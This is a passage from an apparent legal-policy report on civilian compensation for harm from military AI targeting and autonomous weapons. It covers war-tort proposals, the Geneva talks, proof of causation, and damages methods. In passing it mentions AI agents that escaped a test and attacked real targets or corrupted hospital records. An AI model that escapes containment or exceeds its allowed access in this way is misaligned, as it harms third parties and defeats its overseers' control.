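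Fuzaylova (2019), in *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, would extend limited strict liability to semi-autonomous weapons and add an engineering standard for their design. Human Rights Watch considered no-fault compensation in 2015 and found it inadequate. Under the schemes others had suggested for autonomous technology, a victim would have to prove harm but not a product defect. The organisation accepted that such schemes could compensate victims, but argued that victims of grave harm are also entitled to see those responsible punished. It recommended a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

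### Payment for all civilian harm

Six years later, Crootof published a second article titled *War Torts* (2022), which drops both the limit to autonomous weapons and the need for a violation. It proposes that states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that harm civilians. Crootof argues that domestic law already does something similar. It is lawful to own a dog, build a reservoir or put on a firework display, but the person who does so may have to pay for the damage.

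The 2022 proposal leaves much of the design open, including whether states would face strict liability or a standard of reasonable care, and whether families or their governments would hold the claim. In one version, an adversarial branch would deal with fault, and an administrative branch would pay victims without examining it. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, considers international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts as places to bring claims. She wants a permanent system because one-off bodies, such as the proposed commission for Ukraine, help only specific and politically popular groups of victims.

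*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes that a state compensate any civilian its military operations harm. The plan is modelled on an American programme. Since the Second World War, Congress has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for death or injury from the hazards of war. Under the proposal, the state would pay through an administrative programme, much like workers' compensation, and a country could set one up by passing a law, without waiting for a treaty.

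### Liability only for breaches

Haim Abraham, who teaches law at University College London, opposes liability for lawful harm but wants civilians to be able to sue over unlawful harm. In his 2019 article, he argues that injuring civilians or destroying their property in war is presumptively a private wrong, which the state can justify by showing that it followed international humanitarian law. If it did not, civilians could recover damages in the domestic courts that hear ordinary accident claims.

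Making compliance a defence could matter a great deal in practice, because defendants normally have to prove their defences. A family whose house was wrongly marked as a barracks would have to show that the army destroyed it. The army would then have to produce the images, test results and approval records that showed it had been careful, and might lose if it kept them secret. Courts would first have to abandon the immunities that now stop these cases. Abraham leaves the detailed rules for later work.

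For claims between states, Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* also requires a breach of the law of war. Only the victims' government could bring such a claim, because states currently owe their duties under that law to one another. The article allows additional damages to reflect the greater wrong of fighting an unjust war, but not punitive damages.

The table shows how four of the proposals would apply to families in different situations. It uses the broader version of Crootof's 2016 rule and is based on the assumption that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach IHL.

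| Who died | Ronen's duty | Crootof's 2016 rule | Crootof's 2022 regime | Abraham's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People living beside an arms depot, in a lawful and proportionate air strike | Payment | None | Payment | None |
| People in a house that careful analysts mistook for a command post | Probably payment | None | Payment | None |
| People in a house that a well-tested autonomous weapon mistook for a command post | Probably payment | Payment | Payment | None |
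| People in a school that planners bombed without checking recent images | Payment, as under existing law | Payment | Payment | Payment |

If Ronen's duty covers only unlawful wars, a state fighting a lawful war would owe nothing in the first three cases.

### The case for paying without fault

The usual reason for strict liability is that some activities, such as blasting, remain dangerous even with the greatest care. Crootof counts autonomous weapons among them. Only the state that fields such a weapon can reduce the risk, by improving the weapon or using it less, and that state also gets the military benefit. If the benefit is worth the civilian deaths expected from the weapon's known error rate, the state should be able to pay compensation for them and still be better off.

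The law of necessity supports a wider duty. Abraham cites a 1910 American case in which a shipowner kept his vessel tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court accepted that leaving port would have been reckless but still made the owner pay. It gave the example of a starving man who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. If someone who justifiably damages a dock owes its owner money, it is hard to see why a state that justifiably destroys a family's home should owe nothing.

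Abraham thinks the necessity rule could apply in war, but suggests that it might cover only a state's own people. Otherwise a state might have to compensate the families of the enemy soldiers it killed. Limiting the rule to civilians on either side would avoid this just as well. Unlike civilians near a target, soldiers take part in the fighting and may lawfully kill in return.

The American contractor programme gives contractors a legal right to compensation if a rocket hits their camp, even though they chose to work in a war zone, usually for good pay. Villagers who never agreed to the risk and cannot vote for the government that created it have no such right. Donilon and colleagues add that a payment programme would make civilian harm visible and so show the public the full consequences of a war.

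International criminal law could cover ordinary accidents only if states made negligence a war crime, and Crootof thinks this would ruin that body of law. War is dangerous by design, she argues, so if every careless act were a crime for which superiors also answered, every commander would be a war criminal and the label would lose its meaning. Prosecutors would have to choose cases for political reasons or bring none at all.

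She also predicts that, without a civil remedy, public anger after a disaster will push lawyers to stretch criminal law to cover it. The Minab case partly supports this prediction. The UN fact-finding mission called the school strike a war crime, although the reported facts are more consistent with a careless mistake. On those facts, the families could establish a war tort without proving recklessness.

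Crootof hopes that a separate category of civil liability would make governments more willing to pay. The United States offered to compensate the families of the Iran Air passengers within days of shooting down their aircraft in 1988, but would not accept fault while critics were calling the attack a massacre. Germans bitterly resented the clause of the Versailles Treaty that made them liable for war damage because they read it as a confession of guilt. The recent American record is less encouraging. The Pentagon has almost stopped paying even though it can pay without admitting fault, so fear of blame can explain only part of its reluctance.

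Strict liability also spares victims from having to find the person responsible. In 1998 an American military jet on a training flight in Italy cut the cable of a cable car and killed 20 people. Senator Charles Robb urged the Senate to compensate the families. He wrote that it might never be clear whose act had caused the accident, but that the ultimate responsibility lay with the United States. His argument is stronger when a learned model makes the error, because designers, trainers, testers and commanders may each have contributed a little to it.

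### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that if a state can settle its liability for civilian deaths by paying compensation, its officers may come to regard those deaths as an expense. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found evidence of this effect in a much milder setting. When Israeli nurseries began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine made lateness feel like a service they had bought.

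Defenders of no-fault payment can reply that the law of war already permits these deaths, and that states now usually pay nothing for them. Payment would not make an unlawful attack lawful, and prosecutors could still charge a soldier who killed civilians deliberately. But the nursery study suggests that a small payment may be worse than none. Ronen titled one part of her article "The Bearable Cheapness of Life and Limb", and a standard payment of $2,500 for a death, as in Iraq and Afghanistan, seems more likely to become a routine expense than a sum that a government would notice.

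Abraham's main objection is that no-fault payment would blur the difference between lawful and unlawful attacks. In *Frameworks for Accountability* he distinguishes harms from wrongs. If a badly secured lavender plant falls from a windowsill onto a passer-by, its owner has wronged them. If the passer-by instead collapses from a severe allergy to the plant, the owner has harmed them but done nothing wrong. Tort law, which covers private injury claims, generally provides a remedy only in the first case. Abraham argues that international humanitarian law makes the same distinction in war, and that a rule ignoring it would treat the same death as both permissible and wrongful.

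This is a good reason not to call every civilian death a wrong, but it does not show that states should pay nothing for lawful ones. International law already recognises a duty to compensate for damage from lawful activities, most clearly for falling spacecraft. Abraham himself explains that people tolerate everyday harms, such as a bump on a crowded platform, because they are minor, but losing a house to a bomb is a serious harm. He also accepts that governments may have good reasons to pay for lawful harm through an administrative scheme, as they do for injuries at work, and he approves of Crootof's idea of two branches. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a court or a compensation office should make the payment.

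Victims may care less than lawyers do about whether the harm was lawful. Abraham recounts an argument by the humanitarian lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, who imagines two neighbours whose houses an army has destroyed, one deliberately and the other as permitted collateral damage. Their losses are identical, but only the first has a claim under existing law. Gillard suggests compensating civilians for all their losses, or at least for those a state causes in an unjust war.

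However, if a state could pay without anyone examining the attack, it might never have to explain what went wrong. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation alone would not punish anyone or show victims that justice had been done. A compensation office could publish what it learned about each strike, and a separate inquiry could decide whether the attack was lawful. The law would have to require both, since a government that had already paid would have little reason to volunteer the information.

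Another complaint is that the rule would burden the armies most likely to obey it. An armed group that fires rockets from apartment blocks would pay nothing, while the army that fired back would face claims from the families harmed. The group might gain from civilian deaths, because each would add to its enemy's costs. Crootof's defence against claims by victims who take unreasonable risks would not help the army, because the families did not choose where the group put its rockets.

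This is a strong objection to the 2022 proposal but a weaker one to a rule about malfunctions. States already have to take precautions for civilians even when their enemies take none, but the compensation could be large. At the Iran Air rate of $300,000 for each wage earner, compensation for the 1,410 civilian deaths that the coalition against Islamic State acknowledged would come to $423 million. Only some of those deaths resulted from attacks on the wrong targets. A rule that covered mistakes but not the expected harm from attacks on real military targets would cost less, and armed groups could not increase the compensation so easily by hiding among civilians. They could still use decoys to provoke mistakes, and the army would probably be unable to recover its costs from the group.

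Payment might also reach the enemy, which is why the Pentagon bans offers of money that a hostile group would probably seize. A fund in a neutral country could hold the money until families could collect it safely, but they would not get the prompt payment that Reisman wanted. The danger is greater if only governments can claim, because in a war between states the victims' government is the enemy. That government would also decide how to use the money, and Abraham notes that it could spend all of it on infrastructure.

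False claims are a smaller problem than they may appear. Families would still have to prove who died and that the state's forces caused the death. Officials could check claims against the army's strike records, though a war can destroy the family's own papers. Some fraud would probably succeed, but a government could limit it by setting a modest standard payment, requiring identification and punishing false statements, as it does in other compensation programmes. Refusing all claims protects the budget at the expense of the many families whose claims are true.

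The most awkward objection to an AI-only rule is that it treats victims of human error worse. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a house for a command post and a human analyst makes the same mistake about the house next door, then under the rule Crootof proposed in 2016, the state would compensate the first family without proof of fault, while the second would have to prove negligence. She justifies the difference by arguing that an autonomous weapon breaks the link between a person's decision and the killing, which makes fault almost impossible to prove. She presents these weapons as a test case for a rule that states could later extend.

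But the second family also has little chance of proving fault, since the analyst's records are probably secret. In arguing against making negligence a crime, Crootof says it is hard to justify prosecuting a careless soldier for using one weapon but not for using another that did equal damage. Similar reasoning applies to compensation. She could answer that punishment depends on guilt, while strict liability only allocates a loss. But the allocation should also be fair, and the two families have suffered the same loss.

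Crootof's strict rule would also exclude the Minab strike, because the rule covers only autonomous weapons and the strike reportedly did not involve one. The families would have to rely on the ordinary version of a war tort. Even Fuzaylova's extension to semi-autonomous weapons might not cover software that only recommends targets. A state could avoid strict liability by having an officer press a button at the end of an automated process.

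These difficulties are a reason to base the trigger for payment on what happened to the victims. A treaty could require payment whenever a state's forces attack people or buildings mistaken for lawful targets, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. This rule would cover the cases of the tired analyst, the autonomous weapon and Maven without a dispute about how much autonomy each system had. It would not cover the people beside the arms depot. They have a morally similar claim to payment, but persuading states to accept it would be much harder.

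### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their statements on responsibility have largely reaffirmed existing law. Under guiding principles the parties endorsed in 2019, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also call for accountability under applicable international law and a responsible chain of command. In 2022 the treaty's expert group recorded that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons.

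A state that accepts these statements can hardly argue that a machine's act was not its own, which helps victims. But the statements do not help victims of a malfunction that happened despite reasonable care, the case the no-fault proposals address.

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

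That was not enough, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the group has drafted it.

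The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The reported dispute was about whether states need new rules on the weapons themselves, such as a requirement of human control. These rules could still help victims indirectly. If a treaty required meaningful human control, a state that fielded a weapon without it would be in breach and would owe reparation for the resulting harm, even if its engineers had tested the weapon thoroughly. A state that kept the required control and still hit the wrong house would owe nothing unless the drafters added a separate duty to compensate.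 They could add one in 2027 or 2028, but Russia or the United States could block it under the consensus rule.

Even a generous compensation clause might not cover harm involving decision-support systems like Maven, because the talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention. National legislation of the kind Donilon and colleagues propose would cover harm from a state's military operations whatever equipment they used.

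## Proving the claim and setting the sum

A state that had agreed to pay regardless of fault could still defeat many claims for lack of proof. Under strict liability, victims do not have to show that anyone was careless, but they must still show that the state's system or forces were involved, that this contributed to the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In war, much of the evidence is in the files of the armed force that caused the harm.

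### Showing that the state was involved

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine-learning software had helped to identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first told journalists who asked about al-Rawi that there was no indication of AI use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore meant.

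The military accepts that it unintentionally killed al-Rawi, and it sent his family a letter of condolence, though his brother says they received no money. The family could use the military's admission to prove American involvement, but if compensation depended on the involvement of AI, they would have little to offer a court except Moore's interview.

The necessary record may not exist. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. Keeping such a record should not be difficult, because the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products.

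State involvement is easier to prove when an agency stops someone's benefits, because the agency sends a letter, than when an AI agent attacks someone online and the victim may see only fake accounts and strange traffic. In the British test, the AI Security Institute could link ten runs to real targets from its own records. An outsider would have had to rely on the institute to come forward.

### A stale record, a recommendation and a human approval

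Suppose a database still lists a school as a barracks. Targeting software reads the entry and recommends the building as a target, and an officer approves the strike after looking at the screen for a minute. Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular factor. The strike would not have happened without the old entry or without the officer's approval, so both are "but for" causes. But if planners working by hand would have found the same entry and chosen the same building, the software is not a "but for" cause.

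American officials could make that argument about Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In their account, the base was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, analysts had missed the signs of a school, and a closer look by AI might even have prevented the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Prospect, a British magazine, suggested that AI tools working from outdated data might have misread the building. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's findings, which, despite the title, also included old intelligence and staff cuts. These accounts disagree more about which part of the events to call the cause than about what happened.

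Under a looser test, claimants would have to show that the software made a material contribution, perhaps by moving the building up the list or by leaving the officer a minute to decide instead of an hour. The International Court of Justice (2022), in its judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war of 1998 to 2003, required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It added that the existence of other causes does not by itself release a state. That principle would help the school's families, but under a rule limited to harm caused by AI they would still need records showing what the software contributed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as the Oregon television station KTVZ reported. A state could offer the same defence whenever a person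 had approved the strike.

Under a rule that covers all of a state's operations, the family does not have to divide the blame among the clerk who left the entry unchanged, the software and the officer, because the state is responsible for all three. The family has to prove that the state's missile hit the building and killed people inside.

Under a rule that covered only attacks on mistaken targets, a victim's family would have to show what the attacker was aiming at. The UN mission's finding about the point of impact deals with that at Minab, but Al-Rawi's family would have to find out whether the car was the intended target and, if so, whether it was a military target. Only a rule that also paid for expected harm to bystanders would spare them that inquiry.

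When two armies fight in the same place, it can be hard to tell whose weapon did the damage. The Court noted that in some cases one state may have to pay for the whole injury, while in others a court should divide responsibility among those who caused it. Ugandan and Rwandan troops fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani. The Court accepted about 1,900 injured civilians as a plausible total but could not work out Uganda's share.

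### Enemy interference

Enemy interference raises a different question of cause, because someone outside the state is trying to produce the error. Decoys, for example, are known to hinder Maven. If an armed group disguises a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher and an officer accepts the software's recommendation to strike it, the group, the software and the officer have all contributed to the farmer's death.

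The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers defective products, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also helped cause the damage, but it allows a reduction when the injured person was at fault. By analogy, the farmer's family would recover in full.

If the victims' own government had planted the decoy, a family's claim should still survive, because the family is not responsible for what its government did. A claim by the government itself could reasonably be reduced or rejected.

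The case is harder if an enemy hijacks a drone and fires it, because a rule about attacks by the state's forces would not apply. Drafters would have to decide whether deploying the weapon is enough to make the state liable, much as launching a satellite is under the space convention. Whatever they decide, the state should have to prove the hijacking, because it holds the drone's logs and could easily claim a hack that a family would struggle to disprove.

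### Losses that count

The requirement of a direct link also limits which losses a court will compensate. Congo asked for about $5.7 billion for damage to its economy as a whole and received nothing for it. Congo also relied on surveys of "excess mortality", meaning deaths above the number expected in ordinary years. The Court set these aside because they could not show which deaths resulted directly enough from Uganda's unlawful acts.

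Similar difficulties would arise if software mistook a water plant for a weapons store. The families of workers killed at the plant would have a clear claim, but it would be much harder to tell who died weeks later because of contaminated water and who would have fallen ill anyway.

The European directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. A Dutch hospital that lost its patient records to an escaped agent therefore could not claim, but a patient whose treatment went wrong as a result might be able to.

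### Inferences from missing evidence

International courts can let a claimant who has no access to the evidence rely more on inference. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or produce direct evidence that Albania knew about them. The International Court of Justice held that a state in that position should have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because Albania alone controlled the territory. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the minelaying, because it had kept a close watch on the channel and had lookout posts from which its soldiers could have seen it.

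The 2022 judgment applied the same principle to Congo, which could not gather evidence in its Ituri district because Uganda had occupied it. The judgment also reversed the burden of proof there, so Uganda had to pay for an injury unless it showed that its failures as an occupier had not caused it. Outside Ituri, the burden stayed with Congo.

In an AI claim, the defendant would have exclusive control of data instead of territory. Iran has the site in Minab and any missile fragments, but the United States has the target file. The Court accepts that the burden of proof can be flexible when the defendant is better placed to establish a fact. In a 2010 case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom Congo had detained and expelled, it reasoned that a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed the proper procedure. By the same reasoning, an army that says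 it checked a target should be able to produce records of the check.

The Court has been cautious about taking this further, and refuses to presume that missing evidence would have supported the other side. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain itself withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. An army that kept its targeting records secret could expect the same treatment.

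### Disclosure and presumptions in European product law

European Union governments have gone further for people who sue manufacturers. Their national rules under the directive will apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May). The directive counts software as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but gets two kinds of help.

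The first is disclosure, which lets the court order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer cannot withhold evidence because it contains trade secrets, although the court can restrict who sees them.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain precisely how it works.

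Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies that build them put claimants at a systematic evidentiary disadvantage. Presumptions are one way to correct this. The EU considered a separate directive on AI liability but never adopted it.

The directive does not apply directly to a government that writes its own targeting software and uses it in war, because it covers only products supplied or put into service in the course of a commercial activity. It is still a useful model for a treaty or a national compensation law, because it counts withheld evidence against the defendant. An army could refuse to disclose its target file, but the tribunal would then presume whatever the file might have disproved.

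### What records an AI claim would need

To prove what the software contributed to a strike, a claimant would need most of the following:

- the strike record, with the time, place, weapon and unit
- the system's recommendation, with its ranking and confidence score
- the data behind the recommendation, with the date of each image and database entry
- the version of the model, and its test results on similar targets
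- a log of what the operator saw, for how long, and who approved the strike
- any signs of tampering

Under a rule that covered all operations, the family would need only the strike record, and a missile fragment would often be enough in its place. The state would want the other records for its own purposes, such as proving that an enemy had hijacked the weapon or recovering money from a supplier.

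Secrecy can block access to the evidence a claimant needs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that Congress and the public often cannot see whether the military's use of AI complies with the law of war. It also questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor systems whose inner workings belong to the supplier. If the Pentagon lacks that data, a court order against the government would not produce it, so the contract would have to require the supplier to keep the records and hand them over. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties, which would collect evidence, had shrunk from ten people to one.

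American courts have long accepted secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence about accidents. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to show the accident report even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no technical details of the secret equipment.

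Congress is considering a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give it reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons and details of AI safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome such efforts but find important gaps. One gap for claimants is that the reports would go to Congress, not to families.

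### Assessing each death individually

The traditional method values each death by what the survivors lost. A tribunal estimates how much the dead person would have earned and given to the family, adds medical and burial costs, and may add a sum for grief. Suppose a man aged 35 earned $4,000 a year, spent 70 per cent of it on his family, and would have worked for 25 more years. Discounted at 3 per cent a year because the family gets the money at once, the family's loss is about $49,000. If he had earned $60,000 a year, it would be about $731,000.

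Assessing each loss individually comes closest to full reparation, but it makes compensation depend on income and works badly for children. Most of the dead at Minab were pupils, who had no earnings and supported nobody. A tribunal that counted only lost support would award their parents almost nothing, so nearly all the money would have to be for grief, which has no market price. The International Court of Justice awarded $85,000 for the non-material harm Diallo suffered through detention and expulsion, which he survived.

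Assessment also takes time and requires documents. Death certificates and hospital records are often missing in remote areas, as the Court recognised in the Congo case.

### One sum for everyone: Congo v. Uganda

Congo claimed more than $4 billion for 180,000 civilian deaths. It started from an estimate of about four million deaths in the war, divided this by ten to be cautious, and took 45 per cent of the result as Uganda's share. The Court found no basis in law or fact for the 45 per cent. Congo also submitted forms recording 5,440 deaths, but most did not include the victims' names, and many listed armed forces other than Uganda's as responsible.

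The Court relied more on a conflict database, which recorded 14,663 direct civilian deaths across the country, and on UN reports. Only 32 of those deaths occurred in clashes involving Ugandan troops, but Uganda was also responsible for what armed groups did in Ituri while it occupied the district. The Court concluded that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths.

The International Court of Justice refused to set an amount for each death in Congo's case against Uganda. Congo had proposed $34,000 for each person killed deliberately and $18,913 for each other death, and a Court-appointed expert had suggested $30,000. The Court instead awarded $225 million for all damage to persons, including deaths, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and displacement, according to UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). Damage to property and natural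 resources brought the total to $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026, according to Ventura's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

Dividing $225 million by the estimated number of deaths gives $15,000 to $22,500 per death. The actual amount per death must be lower, because the award also covers people who survived. The Court could award a single sum because it required less rigorous proof of the amount than of responsibility. Tribunals that do this usually award less to allow for the uncertainty. Congo's case had lasted more than 22 years by the time of the award.

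Part of the Court's reasoning would help accident victims. Congo wanted a higher value for lives lost in deliberate attacks, but the Court did not think that appropriate in a case with so many unidentified victims. On that approach, a family whose house an army hit by mistake would receive no less than one whose house it hit on purpose, provided the state owed both reparation.

### Fixed amounts: the Gulf War commission

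After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) to process claims against Iraq. The UNCC paid about $52.4 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, using money from a levy on Iraqi oil, and finished in 2022. Most of the money went to governments and companies.

People who had suffered a serious injury or lost a spouse, child or parent could choose a fast procedure called category B. It paid a fixed $2,500 per person, up to $10,000 for a family, and required little evidence. People who could document larger losses could claim up to $100,000 in category C, or more in category D. The commission did not ask whether an Iraqi soldier had made a mistake. It also held Iraq responsible for losses from military operations by either side, so a family bereaved by a bomb in Kuwait could claim against Iraq without finding out which side had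 dropped it.

The most useful part of this model for AI accidents is its combination of a small fixed payment and the option to prove a larger loss. The amounts are much less attractive, since $10,000 in the early 1990s is worth only a little more than $20,000 today.

### The claims commission for Ukraine

A similar body for Ukraine does not yet exist. The convention that would establish it opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025, and 35 states and the European Union had signed by the end of that week. Canada, the Czech Republic and Albania signed in 2026, according to the entry *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

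The convention needs 25 ratifications to enter into force. By mid-May 2026, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Iceland, Ireland and the European Union had ratified it. Ukrinform's *Norway ratifies Convention establishing Claims Commission for Ukraine* reports that Norway's parliament has also approved it. A register has been collecting claims since 2024, but nobody has settled where the money to pay them will come from.

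The commission is to decide claims arising from Russia's unlawful acts in or against Ukraine, which include the invasion itself. If a software error causes a Russian drone to hit a family's home in Kharkiv, the family should therefore not have to prove anything about the software. This argument depends on the invasion being unlawful, so families harmed in a war that the responsible state was entitled to fight could not rely on it.

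### What a death is worth under each method

| Method | Sum for one death | What the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| UNCC category B | $2,500 per bereaved close relative, at most $10,000 per family | The death and the relationship |
| Global sum in Congo v. Uganda | Less than $15,000 to $22,500 on average | Nothing individually; the state proves the approximate scale |
| UNCC category C | Up to $100,000 per claimant | The circumstances and the value of the loss |
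| Individual assessment | About $49,000 or $731,000 in the two examples above | Income, dependants and costs |

For the 156 deaths that the Minab prosecutor counted, category B would produce a total of at most $1.56 million, and the highest average from the Congo judgment would produce about $3.5 million. The rates the United States paid for the Iran Air passengers would produce $28.8 million. The methods that pay least are also those that families can use without lawyers or payslips. But a simple procedure does not require a low payment. A treaty could set one fixed amount for every death at the Iran Air rate for a wage earner, $300,000, and the families would still have to prove only the death, the relationship and whose missile it was.

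## How liability changes what states build and deploy

Payments to victims can also prevent accidents. A government that expected to pay $300,000 for every civilian its software killed by mistake would have more reason to test the software than one that expected to pay $2,500 or nothing. The size of the effect depends on whether the payments would affect the officials who decide about testing. Economists have a standard model of how liability affects care, but they built it for drivers and factories, and some of its assumptions fail for armies and ministries.

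### Shavell's accident model

The standard account is Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A party spends an amount x on care, such as testing. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss L, the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)L, and the best level of care minimizes this total.

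Suppose an agency wants to use new software on a mission. A test would cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The test is worthwhile because it prevents $150,000 of expected harm. A further test that cost another $100,000 and cut the chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent only $20,000 of expected harm. Some accidents will therefore happen even with the best level of care.

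If the agency has to pay the full $10 million, an accident costs it as much as it costs society, so it runs the first test. If it pays only $50,000 per accident, the test saves it 1.5 per cent of that, or $750, and an agency that cared only about money would skip it. The test would pay for itself only if the payment per accident exceeded about $6.7 million.

Voluntary payments in war are far below that. If the accident killed 20 people, payments at the American rate for deaths at the Kunduz hospital would total $120,000. Even at the highest rate for the Iran Air passengers, they would total $6 million, which is still too little. American officials value each life saved at more than $13 million when they decide whether a domestic road-safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the 20 deaths are a loss of more than $260 million, and the test prevents about $3.9 million of expected harm.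 A payment based on lost earnings may keep a family out of poverty but still be far too small to make an army careful.

### Negligence, strict liability and the number of missions

Negligence and strict liability both lead the agency to run the test, as long as damages equal the harm and the court can judge how much care was enough. Under negligence, an agency that skips the test faces $200,000 in expected damages. If it runs the test, it has taken enough care and owes nothing for any remaining accidents, so it pays only the $100,000 for the test. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining accidents, which brings its expected cost to $150,000.

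Missions worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to the state therefore go ahead only under a negligence rule. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) first showed that negligence controls how carefully people act but not how often they act.

Suppose an army has 200 possible missions, worth $1,000, $2,000, and so on up to $200,000. Under negligence, it carries out the 100 most valuable missions and expects 0.5 accidents on average, compared with 50 missions and 0.25 accidents under strict liability. The 50 missions that strict liability stops are worth about $6.3 million to the state but would cost $7.5 million, including the harm to civilians.

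Al-Monitor (2026) reported that American forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks into the war on Iran. The former official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The law of war judges each strike separately, so an army can double both its strikes and its mistaken strikes without breaking a rule.

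American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that an activity should not have to be uncommon to qualify. Government AI is spreading quickly, so under the usual test a system could stop being subject to strict liability just as its accidents became frequent.

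Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot observe. Shavell explains that under negligence, drivers may text at the wheel because they expect that nobody could prove it, whereas drivers who have to pay for every crash have a reason to stop texting. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds instead of ten minutes may leave just as little evidence.

An agency also has less reason to test when a skipped test is hard to prove. Suppose bereaved families could prove it only one time in four. Under negligence, skipping the test would then cost the agency $50,000 in expected damages, half the price of the test, so the agency would skip it. Under strict liability, the families would have to prove only whose weapon killed their relatives, which is usually easier.

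The basic model assumes that only the party causing the harm can reduce the risk. This is nearly true of a family asleep at home, but less true of its government, which decides where to build schools. When victims can also take care, strict liability needs a defence for cases where they fail to, and the Space Liability Convention allows one for gross negligence. Without such a defence, a government could claim compensation for every civilian killed beside its bases, and would have less reason to keep civilians and bases apart. Paying families directly would reduce this problem.

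The model also assumes that whoever runs an activity receives its benefits. The AI Security Institute's tests help governments and users in many countries, but strict liability would make Britain pay for every accident they caused. Britain might then test less than would be best for everyone. Contributions from other states that use the results would correct this better than exempting Britain from liability, which would remove the institute's financial reason to cut the internet connection during a dangerous test.

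### Who feels the cost of a payout

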